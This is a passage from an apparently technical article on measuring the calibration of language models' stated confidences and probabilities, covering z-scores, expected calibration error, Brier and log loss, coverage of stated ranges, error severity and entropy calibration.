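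The z-score is undefined when the stated probability is exactly 0 or 1, because u is then zero. Language models often state such probabilities. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

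An evaluator could replace 1 with a slightly smaller number, but the choice of number then determines the result. For Gemini's answers at 100, the ZMS is about 21 with 0.99, 210 with 0.999, and 2,100 with 0.9999. The variance comparison needs no replacement. It compares the mean squared error of these answers, which is 0.21, with the stated variance, which is 0.

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models existed. The sum of the squared z-scores is Pearson's chi-square statistic, a classic measure of how well a model fits. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) compares about 30 tests for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. According to the thesis, probabilities near 0 or 1 inflate Pearson's statistic, and the econometrician Frank Windmeijer suggested leaving out items with such probabilities.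 One program does this by default for probabilities below 0.00001 or above 0.99999. For Gemini, this rule would discard two-thirds of the answers, including every error the model made with complete certainty.

Another proposal, by the statistician Paddy Farrington, corrects Pearson's statistic by subtracting a term for each item. For single answers, that term is (1 − 2p)(Y − p)/(p(1 − p)). Dividing the identity above by u² shows that this term equals Z² − 1, so the corrected statistic always equals the number of items. As Ebrahim notes, the test can therefore never reject a model.

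### One rare event among a thousand forecasts

Suppose a hospital system correctly estimates the probability that each of 1,000 patients will need a bed. It gives 0.7 for 900 patients who arrived by ambulance and 0.001 for 100 who walked in with minor complaints.

In about 90% of test sets, none of the 100 walk-in patients needs a bed. Each then adds only 0.001 to the sum of squared z-scores, and the ZMS is about 0.90. In nearly all the other test sets, exactly one walk-in patient needs a bed. That patient has a squared z-score of 999, which raises the ZMS to about 1.9. The ZMS averages 1 over many test sets but is rarely close to 1 in any one of them.

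The bootstrap makes this problem worse. When a test set contains no rare event, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.95, so the calibrated system usually fails the check and appears too cautious. When the test set contains one rare event, the interval is wide enough to include 1, and the system passes. Overall, the system fails in about 86% of test sets.

One rare event barely changes the variance comparison. It raises the mean squared error by 0.001, from about 0.189 to 0.190, while chance variation among the other 900 patients has a standard deviation of 0.0055.

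The variance comparison responds just as little when the probabilities are wrong. If walk-in patients need a bed 1% of the time, ten times as often as stated, the expected mean squared error rises by only 0.0009, too little for this check to reveal the fault in any realistic test set of this composition. The true ZMS would rise to 1.9, but in 37% of test sets no rare event would occur and the measured ZMS would still be about 0.90.

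The two checks differ only in the weight they give to Y − p. A third measure in Lane's review, the entropic calibration difference, falls between them. It is a version of the NEES, the check that engineers use for tracking systems, for yes-or-no outcomes, and its target is 0.

| Check | Weight on Y − p | p = 0.7 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance comparison | 1 − 2p | −0.4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
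| Entropic calibration difference | log((1 − p)/p) | −0.85 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| ZMS minus 1 | (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)) | −1.9 | 99 | 999 |

The logarithm gives rare events more influence without letting any single event determine the result. But all three weights are zero at p = 0.5, and no weight can make up for a group with too few events.

### Counting events in the low-probability group

A more direct method is to count how many patients needed a bed among the 100 walk-in patients alone. If the stated probability of 0.001 is right and the patients are independent, this count follows a binomial distribution. The probability that at least one patient needs a bed is then 9.5%, and the probability that at least two do is 0.46%. It therefore takes at least two such patients for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

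With 100 patients, the evaluator would usually miss the tenfold error, because two or more events occur only 26% of the time if the true rate is 1%. With 1,000 walk-in patients, the threshold is four events. A system with a true rate of 1% reaches it 99% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a calibrated system.

The stated probabilities in such a group need not be equal. The expected count is their sum, and an evaluator can estimate the distribution of the count by simulating each outcome with its own stated probability. The evaluator should choose the group before looking at the outcomes, because choosing it to fit a known failure would make that failure look more significant than it is.

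Often the count is zero. If the true rate is r, the probability of no events in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 patients have no events, the upper limit on the rate is about 3%, or 30 times the stated probability. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 patients without an event, and ruling out anything above 0.1% takes 2,995. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would have no events in 2,995 patients only 5% of the time. An evaluator can therefore realistically hope to show that the rate is below ten times the stated probability, but not that it is at or below the stated probability itself.

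### The Brier score and the expected calibration error

The Brier score is the mean of (Y − p)², which is the mean squared error under another name. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Researchers sometimes treat it as a measure of calibration, which *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) calls incorrect. The identity above shows why:

Brier score = mean of (1 − 2p)(Y − p) + mean of p(1 − p)

The first term averages 0 for a calibrated model. The second depends only on how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. A calibrated model that states 0.7 for every answer has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A model that states 0.99 and is right 95% of the time has a lower score, 0.049, although its errors are five times as common as 0.99 implies. A low Brier score therefore does not establish calibration, but the score is useful for comparing models on the same questions because it rewards both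 accuracy and calibration.

The most common measure of calibration for right-or-wrong answers is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated probability and, for each bin, takes the absolute difference between the share of right answers and the average stated probability. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model states 0.9 for half its answers and is right on 80% of them, and states 0.6 for the other half and is right on 65%, the ECE is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075.

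ECE detects the cancelling faults that Spiegelhalter's test missed, because 0.3 and 0.7 fall into different bins. But it does no better on rare events. Lane points out that when the stated probability is 0.001 and the true rate is 0.01, the gap is only 0.009. In the hospital example, this gap applies to a tenth of the patients, so it adds 0.0009 to the ECE.

A low ECE also does not mean the probabilities are informative. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty, with half the answers correct. A method that always stated 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25.

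### How large an ECE chance produces

Like the ENCE, the ECE averages absolute values, so a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. Suppose such a model gives 1,000 answers with stated probabilities near 0.7, and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 100. In each bin, the share of right answers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046. The average absolute deviation is 0.80 times that, so the expected ECE is about 0.036. Individual test sets usually give an ECE between 0.02 and 0.05.

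For n answers in B equal bins, the general formula is

ECE of a calibrated model ≈ 0.80 × √(B/n) × average of √(p(1 − p))

For 1,000 answers in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032 if its stated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.017 if they are all near 0.95. A more accurate model therefore tends to look better calibrated than a less accurate one even when both are perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives this dependence on accuracy for the squared version of the ECE. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias in ECE estimates is largest for well-calibrated models and small samples. It adds that any binned measure that is always positive is biased for a perfectly calibrated model.

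A simulated reference value works better for the ECE than for the ENCE because the stated probability determines the whole distribution, so the evaluator does not have to guess its shape. The evaluator randomly marks each answer right with its stated probability, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the model fails the check. Lane describes a related procedure called consistency resampling, which also resamples the stated probabilities.

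*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proposes a measure without bins. The evaluator sorts the answers by stated probability, multiplies each error by the error of the next answer in the list, and averages the products. Neighbouring answers have almost the same stated probability. If the model is calibrated, their errors are independent with mean 0, so the products also average 0. If the model's stated probabilities are off by 0.1 in some range, the products there average about 0.01, the square of the gap.

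Because the products can be negative, chance deviations cancel instead of adding up, but the measure also becomes less sensitive to simple faults. With 1,000 answers near 0.7, it varies by about ±0.013 by chance, so it could easily miss a model that is right 60% of the time. Spiegelhalter's test would give that model an expected z of 6.9.

Even when errors are bounded, no method can estimate the true ECE reliably for all models, as a proof restated by Chatterjee and Barber shows. A model could be always right when it states 0.7001, always wrong when it states 0.7002, and continue alternating this way across all values. If no stated value occurs twice in the test set, the data look the same as those from a model that is right half the time at every value. Chatterjee and Barber show that their measure is accurate when the gap between stated and true probability changes smoothly or in only a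 few places, conditions they consider realistic.

### Stated confidence and token probability

An evaluator can get p by asking a language model for a number, which gives a stated confidence, or by using the probabilities from which the model generates its text. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the token probability of an answer is the probability of its letter, usually divided by the total for all the option letters. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, so their users have only the stated confidence.

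Stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers, unlike token probabilities. In Dai and Wang's experiments, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B used only eight values on a set of film reviews, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. Its token probabilities were practically continuous.

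Clustered probabilities make it harder to set a precise threshold. On the film reviews, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because no stated probability fell between those two cutoffs.

Dai and Wang warn that when stated probabilities cluster on a few values, most ECE bins are empty or nearly so. But clustering also allows a simpler check without bins. If hundreds of answers share the value 95, the evaluator can count how many are right and compute a Wilson interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers and was right on 85% of those. Each of the three question sets had more than 800 items, so chance cannot explain the 10-point gap.

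Token probabilities bring back the difficulty with z-scores, because many of them lie very close to 0 or 1. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute this to the models' training. Early training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in the data, which favours calibrated probabilities. Later reinforcement learning rewards it for producing preferred answers, and keeps shifting probability towards any answer with even a slight advantage. Further training of Qwen3-4B on example answers reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. The examples came from the same seven tasks as the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

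Neither stated confidences nor token probabilities are consistently better calibrated. Across four datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.235 for Qwen3-32B's stated confidences and 0.283 for its token probabilities. Random numbers had a lower ECE, 0.223. The stated confidences were still more useful than random numbers, because a right answer received a higher value than a wrong one 66% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 48% for random numbers.

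Merdjanovska and colleagues also combined the two sources by averaging the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This raised the number of distinct values on the film reviews from eight to 630 and let a user reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. A finer scale helps to rank answers but does not correct the probabilities, as the ECE, averaged over the four datasets, was practically unchanged at 0.234.

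### Differences between tasks and languages

A single ECE for a mixed test set can hide large differences between tasks. Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.016 for the model GLM4-9B when it chose the most plausible continuation of a text, and 0.315 when it answered trivia questions. Part of this difference may come from how they measured confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes".

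In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) avoids this complication by testing models that always choose from a fixed list and return a probability for each option. The largest model had an ECE of 0.016 over about 20,000 questions in 27 European languages. Computing the ECE separately for each of the 11 question sources and then averaging gives 0.035.

Some of that increase comes from smaller samples. With 15 bins and fewer than 2,000 questions in a typical source, chance alone can give a calibrated model an ECE of around 0.02. But the differences between average confidence and accuracy ranged from −0.071 to +0.091, and they lack this bias because they keep their sign. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar, and these errors partly cancelled in the pooled figure.

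Imam adjusted the probabilities with one temperature, a number that makes them all more extreme or all less extreme. Like the single factor for standard deviations, it cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence at once. The best temperatures for the individual sources ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5.

Language made little difference in this case. On the same questions translated into 26 languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied from language to language with a standard deviation of 0.015, about what chance would produce. But the developers had trained the model for these languages, and it handled them well.

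Results differ for languages with little training data. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared English with 16 African languages on translated exam questions. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages, but not in English. Token probability also separated right from wrong answers less well in the African languages, where a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 60% of the time, compared with 82% in English.

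The cause may be difficulty rather than language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was the same as in the African languages, the difference almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally hard in English, most of the difference remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Neither comparison can separate the effect of weaker confidence from the effect of harder questions.

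Grimbly measured what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. The average was 7.6%. Recalibrating each language separately lowered the ECE but left this share unchanged, because it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence.

### The scale and the wording of the question

The number a model states also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. When Dai and Wang repeated their experiment with different scales, every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers modestly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one from 0 to 100. When they used a range from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence, the stated confidences still clustered near the top.

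This makes the conversion to a probability somewhat arbitrary. If a model writes 95 on both scales, its answer converts to 0.95 on the first and (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 on the second. If 87% of its answers are right, it is overconfident on the first scale and almost perfectly calibrated on the second. A calibration result for stated confidence therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and an evaluator should test the exact prompt that users will rely on.

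Wording changes that don't alter the scale seem to matter less. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of obtaining a confidence from eleven language models, including stated confidence and several methods based on token probabilities. Most gave similar values when the instructions were reworded or when the same answer was phrased differently. They were much worse at giving different values to answers with different meanings, which usually cannot all be right.

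Neither the ECE nor the Brier score detects when a method's confidence does not depend on the answer. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, one method based its confidence only on each question's true difficulty. It had an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17, close to the best possible from difficulty alone. Such a method can help decide which questions to pass to a person, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. An evaluator can test for the problem without an answer key by collecting several different answers to each question and checking whether the confidence changes.

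## Where do heavy tails return in language model evaluations?

When an evaluator marks answers right or wrong, no error can exceed 1, but this limit comes from the marking and disappears when the evaluator scores something else. The same language model can miss a numerical answer by a factor of a thousand, give a wrong answer that does enormous damage, or assign a tiny probability to something that then happens.

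### Numerical answers across orders of magnitude

Suppose a model underestimates two quantities, 10 and 10 million, by 10% each. The errors are 1 and 1 million, so the second squared error is a trillion times the first. In a test that mixes such questions, the few largest quantities determine the mean squared error and the variance comparison. Z-scores avoid this because they divide each error by the stated uncertainty, which has the same units.

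But a standard deviation describes many of these quantities badly. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for probability distributions for 178 statistics, such as the average funding of a certain kind of company. The models chose the type of distribution, and some of their choices were log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the quantity has a standard deviation of 54 times its median, nearly all of it due to rare, huge values. An outcome at the top of the central 95% range then has a z-score of only 0.8.

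Measuring the error as log(true value) − log(predicted value) makes a miss of 10% count the same at every size. Taking logarithms also shortens the tail. If the probability that the true value exceeds the prediction by more than a factor x is proportional to 1/x^ν, the probability of a log error above y is proportional to e^(−νy). This probability falls fast enough for the average of every power of the log error to be finite.

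Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as the effect of a policy. They also don't prevent extreme z-scores when a model is confident and badly wrong. If a model confuses millions with billions and states a 90% range of ±10%, its z-score is above 100 even on the log scale.

Estimates of durations and costs can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models from four families to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks. The estimates were four to seven times too long, often minutes for tasks that took seconds. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents tended to underestimate how much text they would process. An evaluator should therefore also test the mean log error. If estimates are off by a constant factor, dividing them all by that factor corrects them, but a factor that varies between tasks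 is harder to correct.

### Coverage of stated ranges

Taking logarithms of a range and the true value doesn't change whether the range contains the value. Coverage can therefore be measured without choosing a scale, and most tests of stated ranges report it.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used order-of-magnitude questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) drew 1,000 forecasting questions from news articles, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and let the models search earlier news. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) described eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game, and asked 300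 numerical questions about their future, then continued each game 1,000 times to find out how often each outcome occurs. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans of economics experiments and compared their forecasts with results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

| Test | Models | Stated level | True values inside the range |
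|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 3 small models | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 11 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 11 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | 24 | 90% | 22% to 77% |
| Vivalt | 6 | 80% | 65.3% to 82.9% |

The models in the first test hardly responded to the requested confidence level. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained 63% of the answers, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of the distribution it has inferred and neglects the tails, so its coverage stops rising once it reaches the probability contained in that part.

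They also computed an interval score, for which lower is better:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range

Here α is the share of misses the stated level allows, so the multiplier is 20 for 90% ranges and 200 for 99% ranges. GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 28 to 238 between those levels, mostly because of the multiplier, so scores at different levels are not comparable. With 36% of answers outside the range, a score of 238 implies that those answers lay roughly three powers of ten beyond the end of the range on average.

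Qin and Andriushchenko apply the same score to logarithms so that questions about large quantities do not dominate. A true answer outside the range by a factor of 1,000 then adds three times the penalty of one outside by a factor of 10. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Part of this decline may come from grouping questions by their true answers, because the questions with large answers include those with surprisingly high outcomes, which even a calibrated model would often miss. Grouping by the model's central estimate would avoid this problem.

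The wording of the question may partly explain the very low coverage in the study by Hobor and colleagues. Their example question asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could take to mean the sampling error of the underlying survey instead of its own uncertainty. They restored coverage to near 95% in most cases with conformal prediction, which divides each calibration error by the width of the stated range and uses these ratios to choose a multiplier for later ranges. But they had about 30 calibration answers for each model and dataset. With 30 answers, the multiplier is the largest ratio, because 0.95 × 31 rounds up to 30, so one answer with an extreme ratio can widen every later range.

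A range can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026) tested 12 models on data-analysis tasks that involved estimating the size of a causal effect whose true value was known from a simulation. Every model's 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In 72% of the misses, the estimate and the middle of the range were both within 25% of the true value, so a wider range would have contained it.

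In FreeCiv, the models' forecasts were mostly too low. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded their 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time, compared with 25% for a calibrated model. Forecasts were also too low for historical measles data from US states, where 82.3% of outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile. In FreeCiv, the models were given only a written report on each game, so some inaccuracy was unavoidable, but a calibrated model would have given wider ranges to account for it. A simple forecast that added the typical growth in the other games to the current value beat all 24 models.

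Vivalt provides the main counterexample. Five of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, had coverage between 74.7% and 82.9%, which is consistent with the stated 80%. Only GPT-5.1's coverage was clearly too low. Errors also tended to be larger when the models gave wider ranges, whereas Renda and colleagues had found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in older models. The task may have suited the models, since the effects were mostly small and the models were instructed to include sampling error. The 1,459 questions also come from only 36 papers, so the coverage estimates are less certain than they would be with 1,459 independent questions.

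The errors in this test had a heavy tail despite the good coverage. GPT-6 Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, and its mean squared error was 0.021. The median is about 0.36 times the root mean square, compared with 0.67 for normal errors. A Student's t distribution has this ratio at a ν between 2.5 and 3. One of the 21 papers in Astra's test accounted for roughly a fifth of the total squared error. A ranking of models by mean squared error would depend heavily on such papers.

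### How bad is a wrong answer?

An evaluator can score how wrong a wrong answer is. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A score of 1 means a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer, 3 means a wrong central claim, and 4 means a major fabrication such as an invented court case. Three people scored a sample of 519 answers as a check.

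Wang summarises each model with a formula from earthquake research:

log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = a − b × m

If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each point of severity. A smaller b means severe errors are relatively more common. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but non-overlapping 95% intervals for b.

The leading example, a comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, is less convincing than it looks. Both models err on about 59% of questions, and the fitted slope b is 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B. But their rates of errors of severity 3 or more are almost identical, at 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions. The slopes can differ because Wang fits each one only above a cutoff chosen separately for that model. In the full dataset, the cutoff is 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B,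 so the two slopes describe different parts of the severity scale.

Counts of severe errors can differ widely between models with similar error rates. Mistral-Medium-3 and Qwen3-Next-80B both err on about 59% of questions, but Mistral-Medium-3 makes 7,574 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions and Qwen3-Next-80B makes 3,252. Those rates come from only about 30 and 13 answers in a subset of 4,000 questions. A test on such counts, corrected for the number of comparisons, found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the scoring models were harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, they gave nine a score of at least 3, and a human rater agreed with two of those.

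Wang reports that a nine-level scale with a maximum of 4 cannot support claims about true tails, so "heavy-tailed" in this work means only that errors become rarer with severity more slowly than an exponential curve implies. Merging the nine levels into seven or five also changed the ranking of models by b substantially, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.16 with the original. Among standard dense models, larger ones tended to have a smaller b when each model had its own cutoff (a correlation of −0.56), but the trend reversed with a fixed cutoff of 1.5 (+0.84).

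Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the slope of errors on easy ones. The prediction was far too low for 17 of the 21 models and far too high for none. Hard questions made errors more severe at every level, which Wang could not have inferred from the easy questions. An evaluator who has seen only mild errors therefore has little basis for estimating how many severe ones will occur.

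### Equal calibration, unequal harm

The harm that a severity score represents may have no maximum, even though the score does. Suppose each extra point of severity makes an error ten times as harmful. If b is below 1, harm grows faster with severity than errors become rarer, so the most severe errors contribute most to the total harm. Comparing b with 1 is equivalent to comparing the tail exponent ν with the power k for averages of |E|^k.

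A calibrated confidence gives the probability that an answer is wrong, but not how severe the error would be. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, give every answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, and get 900 right. Both have an expected calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09.

| | Cost of the 100 wrong answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $10 each | $1 |
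| Model B | $10 each for 98, $50,000 each for two | $101 |

A rule such as "act on any answer with a confidence of at least 90%" treats the two models alike, although the second is about a hundred times as expensive to use. The evaluator needs a separate estimate of

expected harm = probability of a wrong answer × average cost of a wrong answer

The second factor is an average of values that may have a heavy tail, so all the earlier difficulties apply. If model B makes a $50,000 error on an average of two in every 1,000 questions, about 14% of 1,000-question test sets will contain no such errors, and on those sets model B will look exactly like model A.

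### Log loss

The log loss of a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and 13.8 for one in a million. It has no upper bound, but as the probability falls it grows far more slowly than the squared z-score, which is almost a million at a probability of one in a million.

Log loss causes little trouble for calibrated yes-or-no forecasts. The loss is huge only when an outcome with a tiny stated probability occurs, and if the forecasts are calibrated, such outcomes occur only as often as forecast. For a stated probability p, the variance of the loss is p(1 − p) × log²(p/(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.44, whereas the variance of the squared z-score has no upper limit.

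Overconfidence removes this protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 21% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100, so its average log loss is infinite. If the evaluator replaces a probability of 1 with 0.99, 0.999 or 0.9999, the average loss on those answers is 0.98, 1.45 or 1.93, respectively. The choice affects this average much less than it affects the ZMS.

Log loss is also more sensitive than the Brier score to mistakes about rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecast gives it 0.1%. This mistake worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, the same as forecasting 50% when the true probability is 50.9%. But the first mistake increases expected log loss about 87 times as much as the second.

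Lee and colleagues use log loss for this reason to score forecasts of rare events in a city simulator. The events' true probabilities were at most 5% and averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model beat a constant forecast of 5%. The selection of events explains some of this overestimation, because a forecaster with incomplete information will tend to overestimate the probability of events chosen for being unlikely. The results still contrast with those from FreeCiv, where the models underestimated the probability of extreme growth.

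### Entropy calibration

Log loss is also the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. At each step, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the token a human writer used. A vocabulary contains many rare tokens. Each is improbable, but together they make up a substantial part of any text, so large losses are routine even for a good model.

The loss a model expects on its own terms is its entropy, the average of −log probability over text that the model generates itself. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if

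entropy over its own text = log loss on human text

The condition, which compares an expected loss with an actual loss, resembles the variance comparison. Generated text becomes incoherent if entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

Language models without further training for conversation tend to have too much entropy, and the excess grows as the text gets longer. They learn from human text but generate from their own, so an odd token at one step becomes part of the input for all later steps. Cao and colleagues study this with a simple model. The i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and the learner sees m tokens in training. It generates normally until it produces a token it saw only once. From then on it is derailed and produces high-entropy text. For large m and α above 1, the probability of producing such a token at each step is proportional to

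m^(1/α − 1)

Ten times as much training data cuts this probability by more than half when α = 1.5, but by only 19% when α = 1.1. More data helps less when the tail of rare tokens is heavier, because a larger training set also contains many new tokens seen only once.

They then measured the gap between entropy and log loss in four families of models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of three datasets. α was 0.92 for Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for solutions to programming problems. In the two newer families, the gap was roughly proportional to size^(−0.13) for both kinds of prose and size^(−0.35) for code, so a model ten times as large had a gap about 26% smaller for prose and 55% smaller for code. In the two older families, size made practically no difference for prose.

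The order matches the theory, but three datasets are little evidence for a relationship between two exponents, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The theory concerns the amount of training data, while the experiment varied model size, on the assumption that the two grow together. The formula also fails for the Wikipedia articles, because with α below 1 the probabilities of an unlimited vocabulary cannot add up to 1. The difference between older and newer families on the same text must have another cause, which Cao and colleagues suspect is the choice of training data.

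Users rarely see the excess entropy because developers suppress it. Lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, reduces entropy but increases the log loss on human text. Training a model to follow instructions does the same, and in the largest models it lowered entropy too far. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could correct the entropy without increasing the log loss, if another model could predict how much entropy would follow each candidate token. The procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token at every step.
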